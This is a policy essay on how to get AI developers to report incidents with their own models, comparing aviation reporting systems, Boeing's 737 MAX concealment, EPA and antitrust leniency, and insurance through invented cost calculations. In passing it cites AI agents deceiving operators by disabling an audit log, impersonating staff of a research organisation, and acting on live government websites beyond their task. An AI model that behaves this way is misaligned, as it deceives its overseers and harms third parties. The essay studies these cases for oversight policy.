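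Sanctions can follow a report within a day. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 25 November 2021, and Britain said the same day that it would halt flights from six southern African countries. The United States and many others imposed their own bans within days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting variants. Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant was already in Europe when countries banned travel from the region that had looked hardest for variants. Britain lifted its restrictions after about three weeks and the United States at the end of December.

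South Africa's scientists kept publishing, and in 2022 they reported two more Omicron variants. Hiding Omicron would have gained the country little, since laboratories elsewhere would probably have found it within days. The scientists also belonged to a profession that values publication, and they did not own the airlines or hotels that lost business.

### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds, such as those around take-off and landing. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that set training requirements about this change. The group removed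 MCAS from its report, and the manuals for American airlines' pilots did not explain it. (A jury later acquitted the only one of the two whom prosecutors charged.)

Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training 737 MAX pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered more than 200 of the planes, a discount of $1 million on each if its pilots needed that training.

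On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency issued instructions to pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

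In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. The Justice Department's criminal penalty was only $243.6 million. If silence about MCAS saved Boeing about $200 million on the Southwest order, the expected loss exceeded the saving once the chance of silence leading to a grounding rose above about 1%. This comparison is rough, because disclosure alone would not have fixed the design, which relied on a single sensor at a time. But it would have given the FAA a reason to ask questions and pilots a better chance of recognising the failure.

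Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including the failure modes of any system that acts on the flight controls without the pilots' command. This duty applies before anything has gone wrong, and aviation has separate systems for reporting errors.

The 737 MAX is a strong warning against leaving a dangerous fault in service, but a weaker warning against fixing it secretly. Boeing paid so much because people died, so an AI developer could reasonably conclude that Boeing's mistake was failing to fix the aircraft in time.

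### What varied, and where AI differs

| Case | Expected response to a report | Who bore the loss | How the facts came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | Repair of any crack, whatever its size | The company | A contractor's former employee |
| Canadian BSE | Import bans after one case | Farmers, with public aid | Routine testing |
| Meningitis after 1996 | Subsidised vaccine | Shared with donors | Governments' own reports |
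| Omicron | Regional travel bans | The reporting countries | Scientists' own announcement |
| 737 MAX | Probably more pilot training | Boeing and its customers | Two crashes |

The evidence is strongest for rewarding those who report, because the meningitis study compared the same countries under different incentives. The case for graded standards rests mainly on TEPCO's own explanation and on other utilities' similar behaviour. Such standards may not always prevent concealment, since Boeing concealed a change when the likely response was only extra training. The likelihood of discovery also seems to matter. Countries with a known history of meningitis mostly kept reporting, while TEPCO's staff concealed cracks that were deep inside reactors, where few outsiders could look.

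AI differs most from these industries in how quickly a company can withdraw and restore its product. Fable 5 returned after 18 days, while the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. Suppose the 6 billion loss in the invented example assumed a 180-day withdrawal, and that the loss is proportional to the length of the withdrawal. An 18-day withdrawal would then cost 0.6 billion, and with penalties waived a report would cost 0.18 billion on average, against 0.27 billion for silence. The developer would do better by reporting, even though a report could lead to the withdrawal of the whole model family. However, officials may order a withdrawal more readily if they know they can reverse it in a day, which would raise q. A model can also return quickly only if somebody knows how to fix it.

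A graded standard would also be harder to write for AI. Ultrasound shows how long and deep a crack is, and engineers can calculate how fast it will grow. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure a model's tendency to deceive its operators, or to predict how that tendency will change with further training. A regulator could still grade its response by what a model could damage, and restrict a faulty model's permissions before withdrawing it.

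Repairs are also easier to hide in AI. TEPCO needed contractors to replace a shroud, and a contractor's former employee exposed the company. An AI developer needs only a few of its own staff to patch a hosted model.

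## How aviation protects people who report, and what it does not protect

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Investigators found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

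The American response was non-punitive reporting, a system in which nobody uses an honest report of an unintended error to punish the person who made the error. Writers on AI policy often cite it as a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses it to illustrate confidential reporting, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that similar confidentiality could make companies less afraid that reporting an incident will hurt their reputation. But aviation mostly protects individual people, while a developer with a faulty model family needs protection for a product.

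### Filing a report with NASA

The regulator, the FAA, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the space agency NASA has run it since April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. A pilot who has made a mistake describes it on a form, online or by post. One strip of the form holds the pilot's identifying details, which NASA staff can use to contact the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.

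NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the pilot or others mentioned in the report. They alert the FAA and other interested parties to urgent hazards without naming anyone, and publish lessons in a monthly newsletter and a public database. But NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. The FAA also receives both kinds of report, with the names still attached.

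The FAA may learn of the same mistake from someone else, such as a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was unintended.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
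- The pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she noticed it or should have.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes a report he made to NASA. He had clipped the corner of controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". He trusted the reporting system because NASA could not punish him and had no interest in assigning blame.

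Even a pilot who cares only about money gains from filing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a controller will report the mistake, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000. Not filing then costs the pilot $2,000 on average. Filing takes a little time and removes the risk of suspension, and it does not make discovery more likely because the FAA will not ask NASA for the report. A developer's report about its own model, by contrast, alerts the authority to a danger that the authority might otherwise have missed.

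The waiver is also worth less when discovery is unlikely. If the chance were 0.1%, filing would save the pilot only $20. The public generally learns of incidents inside a developer's own systems only when the developer chooses to disclose them. A reader replying to Accascina said this of all that summer's AI incidents, contrasting them with aircraft, which controllers can see whether or not the pilot reports anything. That was too broad, since Hugging Face published its notice before OpenAI did.

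### Why the regulator does not collect the reports

The FAA asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that its own power to punish would discourage people from using it, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA. Another reason to separate the roles, according to Wei and Heim, is that a regulator may not want to collect reports that make it look bad, whereas an agency with no regulatory duties has less reason to worry about that.

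NASA received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet. It has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976 and has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. In February 2026, pilots filed 69% of the 8,846 reports and mechanics filed 3%. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, five of them about aircraft or their equipment.

Companies may stay out of a reporting system even when a neutral body runs it. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of them withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

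### The airlines' own programmes

Many American airlines also run reporting programmes in which the regulator takes part. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) explains that an employee reports to a manager at the company, who takes the report to a review committee. The committee consists of an FAA inspector and one representative each from the company and the union or employee group. The members decide by consensus whether to accept the report and what should follow. Each must find the outcome acceptable, even if it is nobody's first choice. If they cannot agree on a report of an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept it.

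Once the committee accepts a report, the employee may have to complete corrective action, such as retraining, but does not face punishment. The training record and personnel file do not mention it. An employee who fails to complete the corrective action loses the protection. If a report implicates a colleague who has not filed one, the committee may invite the colleague to report too, and refers the case to the FAA if the colleague doesn't. Two pilots who made a mistake together therefore both have a reason to report it.

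The committee has less influence over the company. When a report reveals a systemic problem, the company may reject the committee's recommendation, though the programme's manager must record the reason. If the company itself seems to have broken a rule, the FAA may handle that under a separate disclosure programme for companies.

Wei and Heim note that these programmes depend on partnership with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. Without a union, an engineer would have no independent representative on a committee that included her employer and its regulator.

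### A duty to report, with protection

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires people to report and protects them when they do. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and people who design or build aircraft have 72 hours to report an event that may pose a significant risk. They normally report to their employer, which then has 72 hours to inform the authority. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send the authority any preliminary results within 30 days of the employee's report and should normally send the final results within three months.

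Authorities may not take legal action over an unintended violation that they know about only from such a report, unless national criminal law requires otherwise. They may not use the report against its author in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, and employers may not penalise staff for what they reported. The same protection covers other people named in the report. It does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. According to the regulation's preamble, people who deliberately fail to make a required report should lose their protection if somebody else's report names them.

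*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) takes the regulation as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment, and suggests combining the two in the EU AI Act. One advantage over a voluntary system is that an AI engineer required by law to report could tell her manager that she had no choice.

### Whether these systems make flying safer

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that reports reaching the central European database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, faster than air traffic growth would explain. The accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards. But it had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, and other safety measures were in force at the same time. The Commission thought the regulation had probably helped,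 but said it could draw "no firm conclusions" about its effect on accidents.

NASA says its reports contributed to specific improvements, including a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical stages of a flight, but concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". There is therefore good evidence that these systems uncover hazards, but much weaker evidence of how many lives they save.

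The reports also cannot establish how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to file them. NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems, but a bird strike often leaves physical evidence. It is much harder to estimate how many misheard instructions go unreported, because they usually leave none.

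A fall in reports is ambiguous for the same reason. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a shared reporting programme for smaller operators, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats a decline in reports as an encouraging sign, but the foundation also plans to watch for "reporting fatigue". During that year it had cautioned that fewer employees might be taking part, AIN reported. A regulator that ranked AI developers by how many incidents they reported would face the same problem, and would probably penalise the most candid ones.

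Trust is also hard to maintain. At a workshop for the Commission's evaluation, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after authorities received them. Each EU country must have a body that enforces the protections for reporters, but many governments had not set one up, and only 4 of 31 industry participants knew of one in their own country.

### Protecting a person and protecting a product

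None of these systems stops a regulator from grounding an aircraft type. Suppose a mechanic tells NASA about cracks in a wing part. NASA removes the mechanic's name, but its alert must identify the part to be useful. The FAA can then ground every aircraft that has the part, while the mechanic keeps his licence. The FAA says it will use what it learns from the programme to correct safety problems.

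The European regulation defines a reporter as a "natural person", which excludes companies, and leaves authorities free to take "any action necessary for maintaining or improving aviation safety". It bars individuals' names from the national databases but does not require authorities to remove company names. A stricter standard, which also hides companies, applies when authorities share information with outsiders about equipment or operations that are not the outsiders' own.

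| Who or what is at risk | Protection in aviation | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot who made an unintended error | No fine or suspension, on conditions | An engineer who set a model's permissions wrongly |
| A mechanic who reports a defect | Name removed, and no retaliation under EU law | An engineer who finds that a model disabled a log |
| An aircraft type with a defect | None | A model family with a shared fault |

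The American waiver of penalties for pilots who report incidents excludes cases that reveal a lack of competence, because a pilot who cannot fly safely endangers future passengers even if the report is honest. Withdrawing a model that deceives its operators is much more like grounding an incompetent pilot than like fining one who misheard an instruction.

The FAA's *Continued Operational Safety* lists reporting defects among the obligations of any company that holds approval for an aircraft product's design. ARSA (2023), a trade association for repair stations, reproduces the rule, which gives a manufacturer 24 hours to report after it "has determined" that a reportable failure or defect occurred. A company that is slow to reach that conclusion gets more time, a weakness that California's AI law shares. The manufacturer still bears the commercial cost if regulators decide that the aircraft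 is unsafe, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

A developer that reports its own model is in much the same position as the manufacturer. Even if a waiver like the pilot's removed every other cost of reporting, the risk of withdrawal would remain, and in the invented case that risk accounts for $1.8 billion of the $2.0 billion. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* may be right that confidentiality would reduce the harm to a company's reputation, but confidentiality can't hide a product's withdrawal from its customers.

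### What AI could borrow

Of aviation's protections, those for individual engineers apply most directly to AI. The engineer who found the disabled log would be safer if her employer could not dismiss or demote her for calling it deception. She would still lose her bonus if the model were withdrawn, even if nobody retaliated against her. A company could fix this by paying the bonus whenever an honest report led to a withdrawal.

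Protecting engineers also changes the developer's decision by raising p, the chance that a concealed incident comes out. Suppose that four engineers know about the incident and that legal protection gives each an independent 10% chance of reporting it to the regulator. Combined with the original 20% chance of discovery by other means, this raises p to about 48%. That is above the 43% at which the developer loses less by reporting than by staying silent, even with the whole family at stake and no safe harbour. The effect depends on the regulator learning which company had the incident. If a custodian removed the developer's name, other companies might still learn something from the report, but it would put little pressure on the developer.

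Near-miss reporting also transfers well from aviation to AI, because less has gone wrong and the reporter has less to fear. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 had information that might have saved Flight 514. A short notice from OpenAI in May 2026, when its staff first saw an agent using the message board, could have prompted other companies to check their own agents. However, a near miss can also reveal a fault that a whole model family shares, so reporting one still carries risk.

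An AI incident reporting system would also need a custodian that developers did not fear. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the technical skill, but it belongs to the department that ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Accascina objects that SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing findings about AI incidents, has no public body playing NASA's role.

A separate agency, the NTSB, investigates accidents. It has no power to regulate, and Wei and Heim say that this has made its investigations more collaborative. It also lets in outside parties, who have a reason to join because they gain access to information about the accident. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. By tracing a fault to its source, such a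 board could allow the unaffected models in a family to stay in use, or give the regulator firm grounds for withdrawing them all.

### Too few developers to hide among

Removing a name protects a pilot because thousands of others could have made the same mistake. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. If there were six, and a custodian announced that one of their models had misled its operators, any of the six could be the source. If the notice added that the model was maintaining servers for business customers, perhaps only two companies would fit, and a description of the training method might leave only one. Yet other developers need these details to test their own models for the fault.

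Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using categories broad enough that each contains many reports. With so few AI companies, the categories would fill slowly. If six developers each filed two reports a year, spread evenly over four categories, a custodian that waited for five reports in a category would publish nothing for 20 months. By then the developers might have replaced the models in those reports.

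An official who received an anonymous warning could also call all six companies and ask whether it was about them. If five truthfully said no, the official would know it was about the sixth, unless the sixth also denied it. The FAA can promise not to look for a pilot who strayed into the wrong airspace because that pilot's identity rarely matters to anyone's safety. But an official who knew that a deceptive model was in use somewhere would have good reason to identify it.

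Anonymity is also weak inside a company. If only four people have read the log, a manager can probably guess who reported the incident. The European approach of restricting what an employer may do to a known reporter therefore helps an AI engineer more than removing her name. Anonymity protects customers better because a popular model has millions of users. A custodian could publish what one of them saw without revealing who it was, but would still have to name the model.

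## Safe harbours: waiving penalties for developers who report

There are so few AI developers that officials will probably be able to identify a company that reports an incident, even if it reports anonymously. An authority can still offer the company a safe harbour, which is similar to the waiver for pilots but protects a company instead of an individual.

### The terms of the bargain

Two American programmes offer this kind of leniency. Since 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an audit policy for companies that find and disclose their own breaches of environmental law. In 1978 the Justice Department began offering leniency to companies that confess to belonging to a cartel, a group of firms that secretly fix prices or divide up customers, and in 1993 it made the offer much more generous.

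| Term | EPA audit policy | Antitrust leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 21 days from discovery | Promptly, and before any other member |
| What the authority waives | The punitive part of the fine, and usually prosecution | Criminal charges against the company and cooperating staff |
| What the company may still pay | Any profit from breaking the rule | Damages to customers |
| Who cannot benefit | Repeat offenders, and companies whose violation caused serious harm | Companies that led the cartel or coerced others |
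| What the company must do next | Repair the damage, normally within 60 days, and prevent a recurrence | Leave the cartel, help the prosecutors and compensate victims |

A safe harbour for AI incidents would need similar terms. In the invented case, the developer might have to send a short notice within 72 hours of finding the disabled log and a full account within 30 days. In return, the regulator would waive its fines. The law could also bar anyone from using the report as evidence in court. That would help the developer less than a ban on lawsuits, because the customer could still sue using its own records. A developer that knew about the fault when it released the model would get no protection. Any other developer would have to repair the fault and test the four sibling models for it.

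Excluding repeat offenders is harder with a family of related models. The EPA refuses leniency if the same facility had a closely related violation in the past three years, or if the parent company's facilities show a pattern of such violations over the past five years. A developer that reported a fault in its server model and later found the same fault in another model in the family would look like a repeat offender, which would give it a reason to hide the second finding. An AI rule could instead exclude only developers that failed to make a promised repair.

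### What the two programmes achieved

The economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's policy with those the EPA found itself, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. The policy's exclusion for serious harm probably contributes to this, since it denies leniency to the companies with the most to hide.

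Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were also more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. They later found that companies that disclosed went on to improve their compliance, though these may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Antitrust leniency has uncovered much more serious conduct. Under the 1978 rules, about one company a year applied for leniency. The 1993 rules guaranteed it to the first qualifying company that came forward before an investigation began, and within about a decade the Justice Department was receiving roughly two applications a month. The economist Nathan Miller found that the authorities discovered more cartels around the time of the change and later fewer than before it, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The evidence is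 indirect because nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

The programme has limits too. Leniency applications worldwide fell by more than half between 2015 and 2020, according to the OECD. Competition lawyers often attribute the decline to customer lawsuits, which a confession can invite and the authority cannot prevent.

### When several parties hold the same secret

In January 2000 the auction house Christie's gave the Justice Department evidence that it had fixed commissions with its main rival, Sotheby's. Christie's escaped prosecution, while Sotheby's paid a $45 million fine and its former chairman went to prison.

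Leniency works on cartels because every member knows about the collusion and only the first to confess gets full protection. Suppose a member thinks there is a 20% chance that another will confess first this year, leaving it with a $500 million fine. Waiting then costs it $100 million on average. The other members can make the same calculation, so each has a reason to fear that another will soon confess.

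If only the developer can see an incident, the company has no rival to beat to the regulator, although engineers who know about it might speak. That changes when an outside tester or a victim also knows. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published their accounts on the same day. Neely argues that each was open because it was certain the other would publish. Both also had reputations for candour to protect, and neither risked having a product line withdrawn.

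A tester or victim has usually done nothing wrong and needs no leniency, so the developer has to report before they go public rather than before someone else confesses. In the invented family case, if an outside tester also knows and has a one-in-four chance of going public, the chance of discovery (p) rises from 20% to 40%. With penalties waived, reporting then costs the developer 1.8 billion dollars, slightly less than the 1.84 billion that silence costs.

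A safe harbour can strengthen this pressure by expiring once somebody else has reported the incident, but it must leave the developer time to act. Amazon's chief executive spoke to officials about the Fable bypass within two days of the model's release, and a rule that protected only the first party to report would probably have left Anthropic with nothing to gain by reporting. A grace period, such as 72 hours after an outsider tells the developer, would give the developer time to check the finding before the protection expires.

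Two developers whose models share a fault most closely resemble members of a cartel. Their models could share a fault if one was trained on the other's output. The developers will race to report first only if the authority tests both companies' models as soon as one reports. If it withdraws only the reporter's models, each developer will wait for the other to go first.

### Proposals for AI, and whom they protect

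The two best-known proposals for safe harbours in AI mainly protect people who examine models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor might fear a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical audit. It proposes protecting auditors and good-faith researchers from legal claims over authorised testing and from losing their accounts. To qualify, researchers would have to follow responsible disclosure practices and not take or misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this by contract without waiting for a law.

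*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise discusses a safe harbour for outside researchers, which a footnote distinguishes from protection for developers. It notes that companies' terms of service can expose safety researchers to bans or legal action. A separate passage suggests that incident reporting systems may work better when combined with safe harbours or other incentives, but the report does not specify which penalties such a scheme should waive.

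Protecting researchers leaves the developer's penalties in place but raises p, because testers are more likely to report a fault if they cannot be sued for doing so. For a family-wide fault that outsiders can find, this could discourage concealment more than waiving the developer's penalties would.

Kolt and colleagues would shield developers themselves from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. They also suggest that developers pay a bond before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. If the authority discovered that a developer had concealed an incident, the developer would forfeit whatever had not been returned. To make reporting the better choice in the family case, with penalties waived, a bond would have to put an extra 4.4 billion dollars at risk, because the chance of discovery is only one in five. Still, the authority would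 already hold the money, so it would not have to win a long court case to collect it.

The summary of GovAI's proposed pilot does not specify which penalties the pilot would waive. Because the pilot would accompany mandatory reporting, a waiver would reward developers for reporting promptly but would not replace their duty to report.

The American government has so far offered leniency mainly to victims. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the White House's AI task force recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents in good faith. The recommendation was aimed at companies affected by AI-driven attacks, so it would help Hugging Face more than OpenAI. The task force also discussed national standards for developers' own incident reports at a meeting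 that month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

The task force had sent developers a sterner message in October, after Anthropic told the government that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Anthropic had reported without any promise of leniency, but the incident was minor and gave officials little reason to withdraw a model.

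### How much a waiver changes

Whether a full waiver changes the developer's choice depends on p. The table keeps the other invented figures, including the $1 billion penalty for concealment.

| At stake | Silence costs less even with a waiver | The waiver decides the matter | Reporting costs less even without a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model (L = 1) | p below 19% | p from 19% to 31% | p above 31% |
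| Model family (L = 6) | p below 39% | p from 39% to 43% | p above 43% |

The waiver changes whether a developer reports in a fairly wide range of cases when only one model could be withdrawn, but in only a narrow range when a whole family could be. Below that range, the developer stays silent even with the waiver. Above it, the developer would have reported anyway, so the authority waives the penalty unnecessarily.

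These figures overstate the waiver's effect, because they are calculated as if it removed all the other costs of reporting (R), including bad press, which no government can waive. For one model with p at 20%, the waiver must remove at least $180 million of the $200 million for reporting to be cheaper. The American state fines described earlier reach only $3 million, so waiving them would make little difference. Antitrust leniency, by contrast, is valuable partly because the alternative can be an enormous fine and prison.

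A more useful waiver would therefore have to cover private lawsuits, but that would take compensation away from people the model had harmed. Congress might move in the opposite direction. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). American antitrust law offers a compromise. Cartel victims can normally claim three times their losses, but a company that wins leniency and helps the victims only has to pay for the harm it caused. A similar rule for AI could spare developers punitive damages while still fully compensating victims.

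Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it. A shield limited to such cases would not cover the disabled audit log, since no user asked the model to disable it.

A waiver also does little to make developers look for faults. If one model is at stake and has a 5% chance of a serious fault, testing and reporting would cost the developer $15 million on average, even with penalties waived. Not testing would cost $6 million if the developer expected to pay for none of the later harm. The EPA tries to reward companies for looking by waiving the whole punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, but only 75% of it otherwise. An AI regulator could do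 the same, but because it would have so little to waive, it might also have to require some tests.

### Rules for withdrawal itself

The main deterrent to reporting a family-wide fault is the risk of withdrawal, so limiting withdrawals would be a stronger inducement to report. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would limit them for every developer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The disabled log would fall far below that threshold, so the developer could report it with little fear of a federal order.

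But a limit that applies to everyone also protects developers that hide incidents. Suppose the authority waives penalties for developers that report, and the limit halves the chance of withdrawal in every case. For the family, reporting costs 0.9 billion and silence only 0.56 billion. If the authority halves the chance only for developers that report, silence still costs 0.92 billion, slightly more than reporting. To encourage reports, the authority has to reserve its gentler procedure for developers that report.

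One such procedure is a fixed review period. The authority might wait 14 days after a developer's own report before ordering a withdrawal, while the developer worked on a repair and testers examined the sibling models. In June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes. A review period needs an exception for emergencies, but officials could easily use the exception so often that the review period gives developers little protection. Suppose officials withdraw the family at once whenever they invoke the exception, and after 5% of the other reviews. Developers can then expect to lose less by reporting than by staying silent only if officials invoke the exception for fewer than about one report in nine.

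The law must also specify what happens when the time runs out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related point about a framework for testing models before release, which lets developers go ahead if the government's testers miss their deadline. The effectiveness of such a check depends on the agency's capacity to finish on time.

A short pause would leave less danger in place. The authority could use a pause as the narrower response described earlier, starting with only the affected model, and let the order expire after 14 days unless tests confirmed the fault. The developer might accept even a pause of the whole model family, since 14 days would cost about 0.47 billion on the earlier assumption that a 180-day withdrawal costs 6 billion. Suppose half of all reports lead to a family-wide pause, and a fifth of those pauses turn into 180-day withdrawals. With penalties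 waived, a report then costs the developer about 0.79 billion on average, which is less than the cost of silence, even though officials act more often than before.

No government should promise to leave a dangerous model running, and few developers would believe such a promise. But a government can commit to a procedure. It can promise to test sibling models before extending an order to them, to give written reasons, and to let a pause expire unless it finds new evidence. It could still withdraw all five models if the tests went badly.

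American administrative law already contains a similar bargain. Before suspending a licence, an agency must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, but it can skip this step if the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Officials could invoke the safety exception in many AI cases, so a developer would need evidence that they used it sparingly. A record of restraint would be more persuasive than the text of the law, but a new authority has no such record.

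A promise also binds only the authority that makes it. California could agree to a pause, and the federal government could still order a withdrawal. Anthropic's bill would reduce this uncertainty by making the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That would make the department's promises more reliable, but no other agency could act if the department were too slow or too close to the industry. Foreign governments would keep their own powers.

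### Insurance against a withdrawal

Insurance could reduce the developer's loss without asking officials to hold back. To encourage reporting, it would have to cover only withdrawals that follow the developer's own report. A policy that covered half the loss from any withdrawal would also reduce the expected loss from staying silent, as a general limit on withdrawals would.

If the family had a 10% chance of an incident each year, and a 30% chance of withdrawal after each report, a policy paying half the loss would cost the insurer an average of 90 million dollars a year, but a single claim would be for 3 billion dollars. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues find in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. They think cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry builds shared systems for collecting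 incident data and setting standards. They also suggest that developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to help cover the most extreme AI risks. A mutual might also cover withdrawals, much like the industry fund suggested earlier as an alternative to public compensation.

Insurers would face the same lack of information as regulators. A developer that had just found a serious fault would be especially keen to buy cover, so an insurer would want to inspect the developer's logs and exclude incidents the developer already knew about. Those inspections might also expose faults that nobody had looked for. But developers in a mutual would be reluctant to show their logs to an insurer owned by their competitors.

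### More risk, and reports that buy cover

Leniency and insurance can both make a developer less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers usually limit it by leaving the customer to bear part of the loss. A safe harbour can limit it by waiving punishment but not compensation, and by reclaiming, as the EPA does, whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. If a developer saved 50 million dollars by skipping a required safety test, it would still have to pay that sum after reporting honestly.

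Excluding reckless developers also helps, but a vague exclusion would remove the incentive to report. In the one-model case, a developer that saw a 50% chance of being judged reckless by officials would expect to keep half of R. Reporting would then cost 0.4 billion, against 0.32 billion for silence. The waiver works only if the developer puts that chance at 10% or less. The law could list the conduct it excludes, such as releasing a model after an internal test had found the same fault, so that developers could tell in advance whether they qualified.

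Developers might also report trivial incidents to gain protection. The EPA's experience suggests that many reports would be minor, which would mostly waste officials' time. A report that played down a serious incident would be worse. The developer in the invented case could file a notice about "a logging error" and, if the deception later came out, argue that it had already reported the incident. To prevent this, the safe harbour could cover only the facts in the report and lapse if the developer had left out something important that it knew. An investigator would still have to prove what the developer knew when it filed.

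## Confidential channels: who is told and who is not

Unlike a safe harbour, a confidential channel can keep newspapers and rivals from using a developer's report against the developer, because only a limited set of recipients sees it. Some of those recipients can order a withdrawal, and whether the report reaches them matters more to the developer than secrecy does.

### What secrecy is worth to a developer

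If exaggeration by rivals again adds ten percentage points to the chance that the invented model family is withdrawn, a public report costs the developer 2.6 billion dollars on average. A confidential report to a regulator keeps the chance of withdrawal at 30%. This example also assumes that R, the other costs of reporting, is all bad press, which arises only if the regulator withdraws the models, since nobody can keep a withdrawal secret. The confidential report then costs 1.86 billion on average, still more than the 1.04 billion cost of silence, so the developer keeps quiet.

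Confidentiality does help a developer that is more likely to be found out. With it, reporting becomes cheaper than concealment once the chance of discovery reaches about 36%, rather than 50%. The full waiver of penalties in the earlier example lowered that threshold only from 43% to 39%. So if rivals really would exaggerate, confidentiality could persuade more developers to report than a safe harbour would.

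If the report goes to a custodian that has no power over the models and won't name the developer to anyone who does, the report itself no longer leads to withdrawal, but the incident may still come out some other way. If the custodian has a 5% chance of leaking, the total chance of discovery rises from 20% to 24%. Leaving rivals aside, reporting then costs 0.86 billion if it excuses the developer from the penalty for concealment, and 1.10 billion if it doesn't. Silence costs 0.92 billion. The developer is close to indifferent, so a small benefit, such as seeing what other companies have reported, might persuade it to report. However, the cost of reporting is this low only because nobody with the power to stop the models is told which ones they are.

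### Four kinds of recipient

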